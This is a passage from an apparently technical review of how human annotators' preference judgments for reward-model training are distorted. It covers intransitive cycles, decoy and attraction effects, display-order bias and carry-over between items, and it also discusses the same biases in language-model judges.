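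About 10% of the first group's answers to this triad were cycles. At the estimated error rates of 13%, 8% and 6%, someone with a fixed ranking of the gambles by their chance of winning would still give cyclic answers about 6% of the time. So more than half of the cycles would probably have appeared even if nobody had a cyclic preference.

In their second experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez went back to showing the chance of winning as part of a disc. Some participants saw only the disc, and others saw the number as well. The estimates were:

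| Participants | Disc only | Disc and number |
|---|---|---|
| 321 students | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 340 people recruited online | 5.8% | 1.1% |

When Birnbaum and Gutierrez combined the two groups that saw only the disc, they could reject the hypothesis that nobody had cyclic preferences. But they suspect the cycles came from an illusion, in which two similar discs look the same, rather than from a rule that ignores small differences. They also tested whether people consider each attribute separately, as the lexicographic semiorder requires. If people do, changing the chance of winning the larger prize from 5% to 95% in both gambles shouldn't alter their choice. The change did alter the choice for most people, including 26 of the 37 students who met Tversky's screening rule for cycles.

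Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, found even less evidence of intransitivity. Of 266 students who chose among a 70% chance of $100, a 78% chance of $50 and an 85% chance of $25, 18 produced the predicted cycle. Nine did so on a nearly identical set, but nobody did so on both, and in the best-fitting model no one had a cyclic preference. However, most people could easily choose consistently here, because the expected values were far apart, at $70, $39 and about $21.

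In another of Birnbaum's studies, 41 of 242 students (17%) produced a predicted cycle, but the data still fitted a model in which everyone had transitive preferences and sometimes made errors. This shows that errors could explain that many cycles, but it is weaker evidence that they did. The students saw each pair only once, so the error rates could not be estimated from reversals. The model also needed its highest error rate, 24%, for the choice between a 73% chance of $20 and a 60% chance of $60, which looks like the easiest of the three.

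The true-and-error model treats every change of answer within a session as an error, even if the person has really changed their mind. It also assumes that people are equally likely to switch in either direction, but in the first experiment with Tversky's gambles, participants slightly favored whichever gamble came second. Applying the model to one person requires many sessions. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) used 30 and presented each choice twice per session, so that errors showed up within sessions while preferences could change between them.

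### The case for real cycles

Most of these tests ask whether a transitive explanation is good enough. Ranyard and colleagues asked whether an intransitive one is better. They simplified Tversky's additive difference model by assuming that, as two gambles get further apart, the pull of the larger prize changes in a straight line relative to that of the better chance of winning. For gambles d steps apart,

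strength of preference for the larger prize = a₀ + a₁d

The same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model turns this number into a probability. If the strength changes sign somewhere between one step and four, the preferences contain cycles. For student 1, the best-fitting values are 2.52 for a₀ and −0.98 for a₁:

| Steps apart | Strength | Predicted choices of the larger prize | Actual choices |
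|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 40% | 42.5% |
| 4 | −1.40 | 20% | 15% |

This model describes 200 choices quite closely with only two numbers. Ranyard and colleagues compared it with several others, including transitive ones, using Bayes factors, which favor models that predict the data and penalize flexibility. For six of Tversky's eight students, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity. For three of those six (students 1, 3 and 6), it also violated the triangle inequality, so switching between rankings is a poor explanation of their choices.

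They then added four replications. Across all five studies, the best-supported model violated both conditions for 26 of the 90 people whose choices were available. Thirteen of the 90 came from studies that, like Tversky's, had screened for cycles. Among the other 77, the model violated both conditions for 19, or about a quarter. The share varied a lot by study, with 11 of 30 people in one, 8 of 29 in another, and none of the 18 students in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues.

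In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues also used each person's choices in a screening session, or on a separate set of questions, to predict whether that person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in the main experiment. The Bayes factors favored a model with such violations for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, but for only 5 of the other 31. Pure noise wouldn't make violations predictable from a person's other choices. A stable habit of switching between rankings might, since switching can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

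It is hard to reconcile "about a quarter" with Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 1% to 6%. Part of the gap may come from Birnbaum and Gutierrez's choice of triad, a, c and e. Someone who ignores only one-step differences in the chance of winning, as Tversky's student 4 seems to have done, has a transitive preference among those three gambles and cycles only on triads such as a, b and c. Another part may come from Ranyard and colleagues' comparison models, which included a fixed ranking with errors and switching between rankings without errors, but not switching with errors. Some of their 26 people could have both switched rankings and made errors. The true share for these gambles is probably somewhere between the two estimates, and neither is much evidence of how often annotators cycle on written responses.

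Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times instead. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference, and slowly and erratically when they are nearly indifferent. Cycles that come from noise should therefore include at least one slow choice. In a rough check of two existing experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a choice fast if the person's average time for it was below that person's median. In one experiment, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity involved only fast choices, and in the other 90% did.

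Their stricter formal test counts A as preferred to B only if, at every time limit, the person has chosen A within that limit at least as often as B. If this holds at every step of a cycle, no model with transitive preferences can explain the choices, whatever the shape of the noise distribution, provided that the errors average out to zero and stronger preferences lead to faster answers.

For example, the annotator with three criteria chooses A over B two times out of three, but A is only one place above B in those two rankings, and B is two places above A in the third. If a bigger gap means a faster answer, the quickest choices will all be for B, so the test will not count A as preferred and will not detect a cycle.

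Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the cycles in both experiments are real. In the most common ones, people behave like Tversky's car buyer, accepting a series of small trade-offs and then reversing them when they see the total. But one of the two experiments is also among the replications that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the two papers are not fully independent. The test could also give wrong results for annotators who rush, because their answers would be fast even without a strong preference.

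The newest evidence also favors real cycles and suggests a way to reduce them. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments, using the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. People were much more consistent when the display made it easier to assess each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's untested suggestion about assessing options one at a time, and strengthens the worry about annotation forms that go criterion by criterion.

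### What each test needs

The table assumes that one annotator, or each of many, has compared every pair in a set of at least three responses.

| Test | Data needed | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle count or coefficient of consistency | one answer per pair | that the answers fit a ranking, if there are no cycles | whether the cycles are errors |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | many answers per pair, such as 20 | that a single ranking with error rates below one half doesn't explain the choices | whether the annotator has a cyclic preference or switches between rankings |
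| Triangle inequality | many answers per pair | that switching between rankings without errors doesn't explain the choices | whether uneven errors are to blame, or whether opposite cycles have cancelled out |
| True-and-error model | at least two answers per pair in a session, from many annotators or from one over many sessions | error rates, and the share of annotators or sessions with a cyclic preference | whether a changed answer within a session was an error or a change of mind |
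| Simplified additive difference model | ten or more answers per pair, for options that differ in even steps | that a rule producing cycles fits better than particular transitive models | that no other transitive model would fit as well |
| Response times | many timed answers per pair | cycles that noise can't explain, whatever its shape | anything reliable, if fast answers don't reflect strong preferences |

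## The decoy experiments: a third option changes the choice between two

Tests for cycles compare a person's choices across different pairs. Researchers can also test whether a preference is stable by offering the same pair twice, once alone and once with a third option. Psychologists call the third option a decoy if it shifts people's choice between the other two even though they rarely choose it.

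Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for instant cameras and television sets. The students knew only two numbers about each product. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind taste test:

| Beer | Price | Quality (out of 100) |
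|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 |
| B | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy for A | $1.80 | 40 |
| Decoy for B | $3.00 | 70 |

With only A and B on offer, 43% chose A and 57% chose B. When the list included the decoy for A, 63% chose A. When it included the decoy for B instead, 75% chose B.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Beer A dominates the decoy, which costs the same and tastes worse, but Beer B doesn't because it costs more than the decoy. The decoy is called asymmetrically dominated because only one of the original options dominates it. That option is the target, and the other is the competitor. The attraction effect is the gain in the target's share.

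The target's share of choices rose in 18 of the 24 cases that Huber and colleagues tested, by 9.2 percentage points on average, while only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. At most 40 students saw each decoy, so the figures for single products are rough.

The effect was smaller when Huber and colleagues compared each student's choices with and without the decoy. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Out of 552 repeated choices, 69 switched from the target to the competitor when the decoy was removed, and 40 switched from the competitor to the target. If random switching is equally common in both directions, the decoy accounts for about 29 of these switches, or 5% of all the repeated choices. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part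 of the effect.

### Regularity

Regularity is the principle that adding an option should never raise the share of one that was already there. For beer A and its decoy D,

P(A, from A and B) ≥ P(A, from A, B and D)

In the experiment, the left side was 43% and the right side was 63%.

Regularity is a weaker condition than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same when a third is added. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" changes that ratio but doesn't raise either word's share, so regularity holds. Huber and colleagues quote the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed.

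A real attraction effect means that the third option has changed how at least some people choose between the other two. Disagreement between people can't explain a violation of regularity, because if every student obeyed regularity, their average would too. A majority cycle is different, since it can occur when no individual has a cycle. Switching between rankings may explain many of Tversky's cycles, but it can't explain a violation of regularity either, because any ranking that puts A first among three options also puts A above B when they are the only two.

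If nobody chose the decoy, however, any change in the shares would break the rule, because one of the other two options would have to gain. Random variation alone could cause such a change. The evidence is that the shares changed in the direction Huber and colleagues had predicted.

### Compromises and lookalikes

A third option can change a choice without being inferior. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often because adding a more extreme one makes it the middle option. Suppose a shop that sells beers A and B adds one that costs $3.40 and has a quality rating of 90. Neither A nor B dominates the new beer, and some people will buy it. But B is now the middle option in both price and quality, which tends to make people choose it over A more often. Similarly, annotators might choose a 300-word response over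 a 100-word one more often when a 900-word response is also on the list.

The similarity effect, which Tversky described in 1972, reduces the share of the option that the added one resembles. If the shop adds a beer that costs $1.75 and has a quality rating of 49, most of its buyers will be people who would otherwise have chosen A. An attraction effect requires the added option to be close to A but plainly worse, so that hardly anyone chooses it. Huber and colleagues suggest that both effects can occur at once. In earlier experiments, the added option may have taken enough share from the similar option to hide any attraction effect.

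### Why a decoy might work

As Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024) report in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, Simonson argued that people want reasons for their choices and that a decoy supplies one. Paying 80 cents more for 20 points of quality is hard to justify, and so is refusing to, but people can easily justify choosing beer A over one that costs the same and tastes worse. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, similarly propose that people actively look for dominance because it simplifies the task.

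Another possibility is that the decoy changes how much an attribute counts. Adding a beer with a quality rating of 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which may make B's 20-point advantage look smaller. For some of the other products, Huber and colleagues tested this with more extreme decoys, which widened the range further and should have had a larger effect. But across the products, the moderate and extreme decoys each raised the target's share by 13 points. So the range may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation.

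The decoy may also help the target by losing an easy comparison to it. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, illustrate this by counting wins. The target beats the decoy and the competitor ties with both, so the target finishes with one win and the competitor with none. In a 1981 draft of their paper, Huber and colleagues compare this to a chess tournament in which a grandmaster can always beat his younger brother. The grandmaster's chances improve when his brother enters, because the brother may knock out a rival who would have beaten the grandmaster.

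Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may take similar options as a sign of popularity. For factual responses, this could be sound reasoning. If three of four responses give the same date for a battle, an annotator who doesn't know the date has some reason to trust it. An annotator who changes their choice because of other responses is therefore not always making a mistake.

### Numbers, photographs and moldy fruit

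Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect largely depends on describing the options with numbers. In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, much like Tversky's discs, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

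Their other experiments used drinks that people tasted, photographs of apartment views, and fruit. Adding a moldy orange to a choice between an apple and an orange left the orange's share almost unchanged, at 62% without it and 63% with it. The overall results were:

| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
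| At least one attribute without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Sometimes the decoy even seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it resembled. Adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reliably produced the effect in 11 of 91 attempts. According to Kato and colleagues, the success rate was 24% in the 37 tests that used only numbers and 4% in the 54 that used pictures or verbal descriptions. A rate of 4% is about what chance would produce.

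The original authors replied in 2014. According to Rath and colleagues' summary, they said researchers shouldn't expect an effect if people already strongly prefer one of the two options, fail to notice the dominance, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues ran an experiment with movies that avoided all these problems and still found no effect. However, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites a 1999 study in which people judged job candidates from video, without numerical data, and did show the effect.

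Written responses are more like the fruit than the beer table. Even if the reply is right, its conditions would often rule out a decoy effect in annotation, because annotators have to read carefully to notice that one long response is a worse version of another.

Decoys might have more effect, though, if the annotation form asks annotators to score each response before choosing. Frederick and colleagues asked 1,945 people to choose between televisions, using photographs to show the picture quality. When people chose first and rated the picture quality afterwards, the decoy had no significant effect. When they rated the quality first, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. However, asking people to estimate the probabilities before choosing between gambles did not produce an attraction effect.

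### When is a decoy really a decoy?

Rath and colleagues also suggest that the failures occurred because many decoys were not asymmetrically dominated in practice. Suppose a person must choose the larger of two rectangles, one 5 units wide and 10 high, the other 10 wide and 5 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. When width and height are compared separately, only the wide rectangle dominates the decoy. But to someone judging by area, both originals (50 square units) are larger than the decoy (40), so the decoy gives neither an advantage.

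They propose testing the options in pairs first. People should nearly always choose the target over the decoy, but choose the competitor over the decoy only about half the time. Star-shaped figures met this requirement much better than rectangles. The stars also produced an attraction effect when arranged in a triangle, a layout in which earlier experiments with rectangles had found the reverse. When Rath and colleagues tried rectangles in the same layout, they found no effect in either direction.

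This requirement limits which responses can act as decoys. If A and B are about equally good, a badly flawed copy of A will lose to both. A slightly flawed copy is more likely to work as a decoy, because an annotator can easily see that it is worse than A but may find it hard to compare with B.

Kato and colleagues ran what they believe is the first randomized field experiment on the attraction effect, using pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans support artists by buying monthly plans. The researchers encouraged randomly selected artists to add a decoy plan. In one example, an artist offers a 300-yen plan, a 500-yen plan with a different reward, and a 1,000-yen decoy with the same reward as the 500-yen plan. They report that decoys significantly increased sales.

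Higher sales are only indirect evidence of an attraction effect. Some fans may buy the 1,000-yen plan because they want to give the artist more money, and for them it isn't inferior. An earlier comparison without randomization shows that other factors can contribute a lot to a rise in sales. Log sales rose by 0.634 more for artists who added a decoy than for other artists. The paper describes this as 0.6%, but it corresponds to about 89%. At the prices in the example, moving every fan from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan would raise sales by only 67%.

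### How a decoy could reach an annotator

Annotators who compare only two responses have no third option on the screen, but when they rank several at once, as they did for InstructGPT, any other response could act as a decoy for a given pair. Suppose an annotator finds A and B equally good, but a slightly flawed copy of A raises the chance of ranking A above B from 50% to 59%, about the average gain in the 1982 experiment. The reward model would then fit a score difference of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, between two responses the annotator considers equal.

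These errors would roughly cancel out across many prompts if A-like and B-like responses were equally likely to have flawed copies, but they may not be. A language model that usually answers in one style will produce several versions of it, some a little worse than others. The best response in that style is then more likely to have a decoy beside it, so rankings could systematically favor the style the model already uses most. The experiments on consumers make this plausible, but they don't show that it happens with text.

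Developers can also take just one pair from a larger set. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, rank four responses to each prompt and keep only the best and the worst. This should limit the damage a decoy can do. If A and B are competing for first place, neither is likely to come last, so the label will usually record a preference for A or B over some clearly weaker response. A decoy may have decided whether A or B ranked first, but the label is correct in either case.

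An annotator who compares several pairs for the same prompt may still remember a response from an earlier pair, and that response could also act as a decoy even though it is no longer on the screen.

### Near-duplicates and split votes

Similar responses can also mislead a reward model when nobody's preferences shift, as in Xu and colleagues' Oppenheimer experiment. This can happen with a single annotator too, such as one who prefers a detailed answer to a brief one 60% of the time.

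Suppose each query shows one brief answer and two nearly identical detailed ones, and the annotator picks the best. In 100 queries, the brief answer wins 40 times and each detailed answer wins 30 times. If the developer records each winner as beating both of the others, the labels are:

| Recorded comparison | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Brief over detailed | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Detailed over brief | 60 × 1 = 60 |
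| One detailed answer over the other | 60 × 1 = 60 |

Of the 140 labels that compare a brief answer with a detailed one, 60 favor the detailed answer. The reward model will therefore give a detailed answer a 43% chance of beating a brief one, when the true figure is 60%. It will score the brief answer higher, and training will push the language model towards the style that this annotator chooses less often. Fitting the three-way choices directly gives the same estimate, since 30/(30 + 40) is also 43%.

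The error in this example comes from recording only the winner of a larger set, and a full ranking fixes it. When the annotator wants detail, both detailed answers rank above the brief one, and otherwise both rank below it. This gives 120 labels for detailed over brief and 80 for the reverse, so detailed answers win the correct 60% of comparisons. Keeping only the best and worst answers also works, giving 60 labels for detailed over brief and 40 for the reverse.

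Near-duplicates and decoys can therefore have opposite effects on an answer's chance of winning. Several equally good detailed answers split the wins among themselves, while a slightly worse detailed answer may help the best one win. A developer who sees only the final labels couldn't easily tell how much each effect contributed.

### Tests with text and with language models

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) is closer to annotation than most decoy experiments because its participants judged text. Liu and He asked 540 crowdworkers to read web pages about three possible links between medicines and COVID-19, such as whether hydroxychloroquine could treat it, and to rate each page's credibility. They included an obviously false page in some participants' search results to test whether this decoy would make a subtler piece of misinformation look more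 credible.

Across all sessions, the decoy made no significant difference on any of the three topics. Liu and He then examined four subgroups, such as people who had opened the decoy first. In three of the twelve comparisons, the rating of the subtler page rose significantly, each time in a different subgroup and on a different topic. In another, the rating fell from 3.97 to 3.40. These scattered results are weak evidence of a decoy effect in people. The participants also rated pages one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether a decoy changes a choice between two.

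None of these experiments tested whether people choose differently between two model-written responses when a flawed copy of one is added. A direct test would show the same annotators the two responses with and without a flawed copy, and vary which response is copied.

The evidence is stronger for language models, at least when the options are described with numbers. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate, the target, had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the target in both respects but had more experience in patient care than the other candidate. Averaged over every order of presentation, adding a decoy made both models more likely to choose the target in all six occupations, except when GPT-4 was hiring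 a mechanical engineer. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) got less clear results in *Instructed to Bias*, which tested several models on choices between products with different prices and quality ratings. When the decoy was meant to help the cheaper product, Flan-T5 chose that product 20 percentage points more often. When the decoy was meant to help the expensive product, it chose that product 18 points less often. Both changes favored the cheaper product, so the model may have been reacting to the longer list rather than to dominance.

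Liu and He also gave their web pages to nine language models. When GPT-4o's earlier ratings stayed in the prompt, it rated the subtler misinformation significantly higher with the decoy than without it on all three topics. For one topic, the average rose from 3.02 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. When each query had a fresh prompt, the increase was significant on only one topic. The comparisons between models are less reliable, because the published table gives Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku identical average ratings for the subtler page but different test results.

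All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models that developers use as judges in 2026. Developers can still remove one possible source of decoys by giving the judge each pair in a fresh prompt, without other responses or earlier verdicts.

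## Side and sequence: what annotators' choices owe to display order

Even without a decoy, one of two responses has to come first, and position can affect choice. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares of choices, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%.

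Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. The psychologists found the effect by accident, after they had tried and failed to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They suggest that people were following a shopper's habit of looking past the first items in case something better comes later.

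Identical stockings are the extreme case of a close pair, because they do not differ in quality. If annotators are like the passersby who chose between the stockings, asking them to justify their choices will not reveal a position effect.

The direction of the effect is less dependable. Nakajima and colleagues found that when Japanese supermarket shelves held two rows of an identical product side by side, shoppers took 54% of the items from the right-hand row. An earlier study in California had found that shoppers preferred the middle. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the preference depends partly on which hand people use. In a mock shop with four rows, people using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. That explanation wouldn't apply to an annotator clicking a button. They also cite an experiment with athletic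 socks in which people favored the right only under time pressure. Time pressure could well affect annotators too, since they have a reason to hurry if they are paid per comparison.

### People comparing model responses

Nvidia's preference datasets suggest how large the effect of display order could be in practice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators read a prompt and two responses, rated each response on qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose the better one, with no option to call a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. The second response won 41.6% of the tasks and the first won 36.5%. In the rest, the average rounded to no preference.

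About 7,100 pairs had a winner, so the gap in favor of the second response is much too large to be chance. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. The second response also got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first. The second responses may really have been better, or display order may have affected the ratings too, since annotators could see both responses when they rated them.

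The strength of annotators' preferences is mild evidence for a real position effect. Annotators found the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the second response's 5.1-point overall lead. Annotators who aren't allowed to declare a tie might well use position to break one. If the lead came from stronger models being placed second, clear preferences should favor the second response at least as much as slight ones do, and they don't.

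The next dataset in the series has over 40,000 comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report the average preference on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better):

| Type of task | Comparisons | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 |
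| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 |

The overall average is almost zero only because annotators lean towards the first response on code tasks and slightly towards the second on the others. The code average is about six standard errors from zero, while none of the other three is much more than two. The researchers call the position effect low because the averages are small compared with the standard deviation, which is about 2. But most of that spread presumably comes from differences in quality between responses, so the comparison shows that position matters much less than quality, not whether it matters at all. Here too, the two sides may have had different mixes of models.

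In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, showing each model equally often as response A and response B. Three annotators judged each pair on a smartphone and could choose A, B or a tie. Watts and colleagues found no particular preference for either side. This is the best evidence that a shared position effect can be small, although the tie option may have helped by letting annotators call close pairs ties.

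They also repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides flipped, and over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same on average. However, each verdict was a majority vote of three, and they don't report whether the same people saw both orders. Majority votes hide a lot of individual inconsistency. If each annotator errs 14% of the time and there are no ties, the majority will be wrong about 5% of the time, so two majority verdicts will match about 90% of the time. But each annotator's own two answers will match only 76% of the time. Individual agreement can be even lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favored the same response 68% of the time.

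In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), Koo, Lee and colleagues tested 75 crowdworkers for a position effect, using 750 pairs of answers to 25 questions. They counted how often people chose the first answer in both orders, or the last answer in both. They report only the larger of the two figures, which was 20%. Someone choosing at random would pick the first answer in both orders 25% of the time, and someone with a firm preference would never do so.

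Noise alone could explain the 20% that Koo and colleagues treat as a sign of bias. An annotator with no position effect and an error rate e will choose the first answer in both orders with probability e(1 − e), and the second answer in both orders equally often. At an error rate of 28%, each probability is about 20%. A reader would need both rates to separate a position effect from noise. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives both for language-model judges, which clearly favoured the first response: they chose it in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in 4.2%.

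Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had human annotators and language models compare translations, but swapped the display order to test for order effects only in the models. They explain that people who see a pair again in reverse may remember a sentence or their earlier judgment, which would contaminate the test. That is a good reason not to show one person both orders a few minutes apart, but researchers can still measure the average effect by showing each order to a different, randomly chosen group of annotators.

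Researchers can't always recover the effect of display order from published data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three sets of human preferences and randomly assigned the responses to A and B after people had judged them. Researchers therefore can't use an even split between A and B in such data to tell which side people favored.

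### Adding display order to the Bradley-Terry model

One extra number is enough to include display order in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(first) − s(second) + b))

A positive b favors the response shown first, and a negative b favors the one shown second. When the two scores are equal, the odds of choosing the first response are e^b. If the two sides in HelpSteer2-Preference were otherwise balanced, and if every pair were close, the split would imply

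b = ln(36.5 / 41.6) ≈ −0.13

The effect of this b on a choice depends on how different the responses are:

| Pair | Chance of choosing A with no position effect | A shown first | A shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have equal scores | 50% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| A scores 2 points more | 88.1% | 86.6% | 89.4% |

Position shifts the choice probability by about three percentage points for the close pair and about one and a half for the clear pair. The same change in score has less effect on the clear pair because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards either end.

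The estimate of −0.13 is rough even if the sides were balanced. Real datasets include pairs in which one response is clearly better, and position affects those choices less, so b would have to be further from zero to produce the same overall split. For example, if half the pairs had equal scores and the other half differed by 2 points, b would have to be about −0.18. Combining several annotators has the opposite effect. If each annotator chooses the second of two equal responses 52% of the time, the majority of three will choose it 53% of the time, so the combined labels slightly exaggerate each annotator's preference for the second position.

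The sign of b may also depend on the task, as the code comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference suggest. A model judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) favoured the second statement in one study but hardly did so in another. A developer therefore can't safely apply an estimate of b from one kind of prompt to another.

### What randomizing the sides can and can't do

If a developer compares an old model with a new one and always shows the new one second, the reward model will attribute the position effect to whatever distinguishes the new model's responses, such as their length or tone. Randomizing the order prevents this. With b at −0.13, the new model then wins 50% of the comparisons between equally good responses, the average of 46.7% in one position and 53.3% in the other.

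Randomizing the display order doesn't make annotators any less biased toward one side. Each pair usually gets only one label, so the bias doesn't cancel out within a pair. It favors whichever response appears on the side the annotator prefers, which adds noise across the dataset.

When b is as small as −0.13, the extra noise is negligible. In the clear pair above, randomizing lowers the average chance of choosing A from 88.1% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A strong position effect lowers it more. Suppose b is 1 for an annotator who would choose the better of two responses 60% of the time without a position effect. They would choose it 80% of the time when it comes first but only 36% when it comes second, for an average of 58%. For the clear pair, the average would fall from 88% to 84%, and a reward model fitted to those labels would put A about 1.7 points ahead instead of 2.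 Collecting more labels wouldn't restore the difference, because randomizing the sides shrinks it on average.

An even split between the sides can also hide strong position effects in individual annotators. If half the annotators have a b of 1 and the other half a b of −1, the first and second responses will each win half the time overall. The even split in PARIKSHA therefore rules out a large lean that annotators share, but not opposite leans in different annotators. To detect those, a developer has to record which side each response was on and who judged it.

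### Carry-over from earlier items

Annotators work through long lists, and what they have just seen can affect the next answer. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets. They predicted each answer from the same worker's previous answer and from a reference answer, supplied by experts or by averaging many workers:

current answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × reference answer + noise

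For yes-or-no tasks, they used the logistic version of this equation. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ should be zero. A positive value means that answers shift towards the previous answer, and a negative value means that they shift away from it.

Mathur and colleagues found effects in both directions. In two of the tasks, workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer. One task asked which of two described events had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁, the coefficient for the previous answer, was −0.567. A worker with a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one would have a 36% chance of repeating it. In the other task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, β₁ was −0.169, which would reduce 50% to 46%. Mathur and colleagues suggest two explanations. Workers may feel that the other answer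 is due, like a gambler who expects tails after a run of heads, or an item may look different in contrast with the one before it.

Scores for machine translations moved the other way, with workers giving slightly higher scores after a good translation than after a bad one. They rated how well each translation preserved the meaning, on a 100-point scale. β₁ was only 0.030 for reliable workers, but 0.192 for workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks. With one worker per translation, scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-quality translation than after a low-quality one. Averaging 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order and so shared the error.

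The remedy is to give every worker a separate random order. Carry-over then becomes independent noise, which averages out over several workers. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so any single pair benefits less, but the errors should still tend to cancel across the dataset.

None of these tasks asked people to choose the better of two model responses. In such choices, an annotator who has picked the left-hand response five times in a row could easily feel that the right is due and become readier to pick it. The drift in translation scores seems less of a threat. If an excellent earlier response makes an annotator more generous, both responses in the next pair should benefit about equally. A criterion might carry over to the next pair more easily than a score. An annotator who has just caught an invented quotation may check the next pair for accuracy and pay less attention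 to style, which would be one way of switching between rankings.

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that annotators' judgments depend on the order in which they see items. Their annotators labeled tweets as hate speech or offensive language instead of comparing them, so this too is indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons.

### Fatigue and the annotator's state

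In the translation data, carry-over weakened as reliable workers progressed through a batch. Mathur and colleagues divided each batch of 100 sentences into thirds, and for these workers β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. They think workers were still learning how to use the scale at the beginning. Workers who had failed the quality checks showed no improvement. Fatigue might still make carry-over worse during a full day or a month of annotation, but a batch of 100 sentences is too short to test this.

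Fatigue could increase a position effect even if the annotator's lean stayed the same. If a tired annotator gives differences in quality half their usual weight, a score difference of 2 has the effect of a difference of 1. Without a position effect, the chance of choosing the better response then falls from 88% to 73%, where the logistic curve is steeper. When b is −0.13, showing the better response first lowers that chance by about 2.6 percentage points, up from 1.4 without fatigue.

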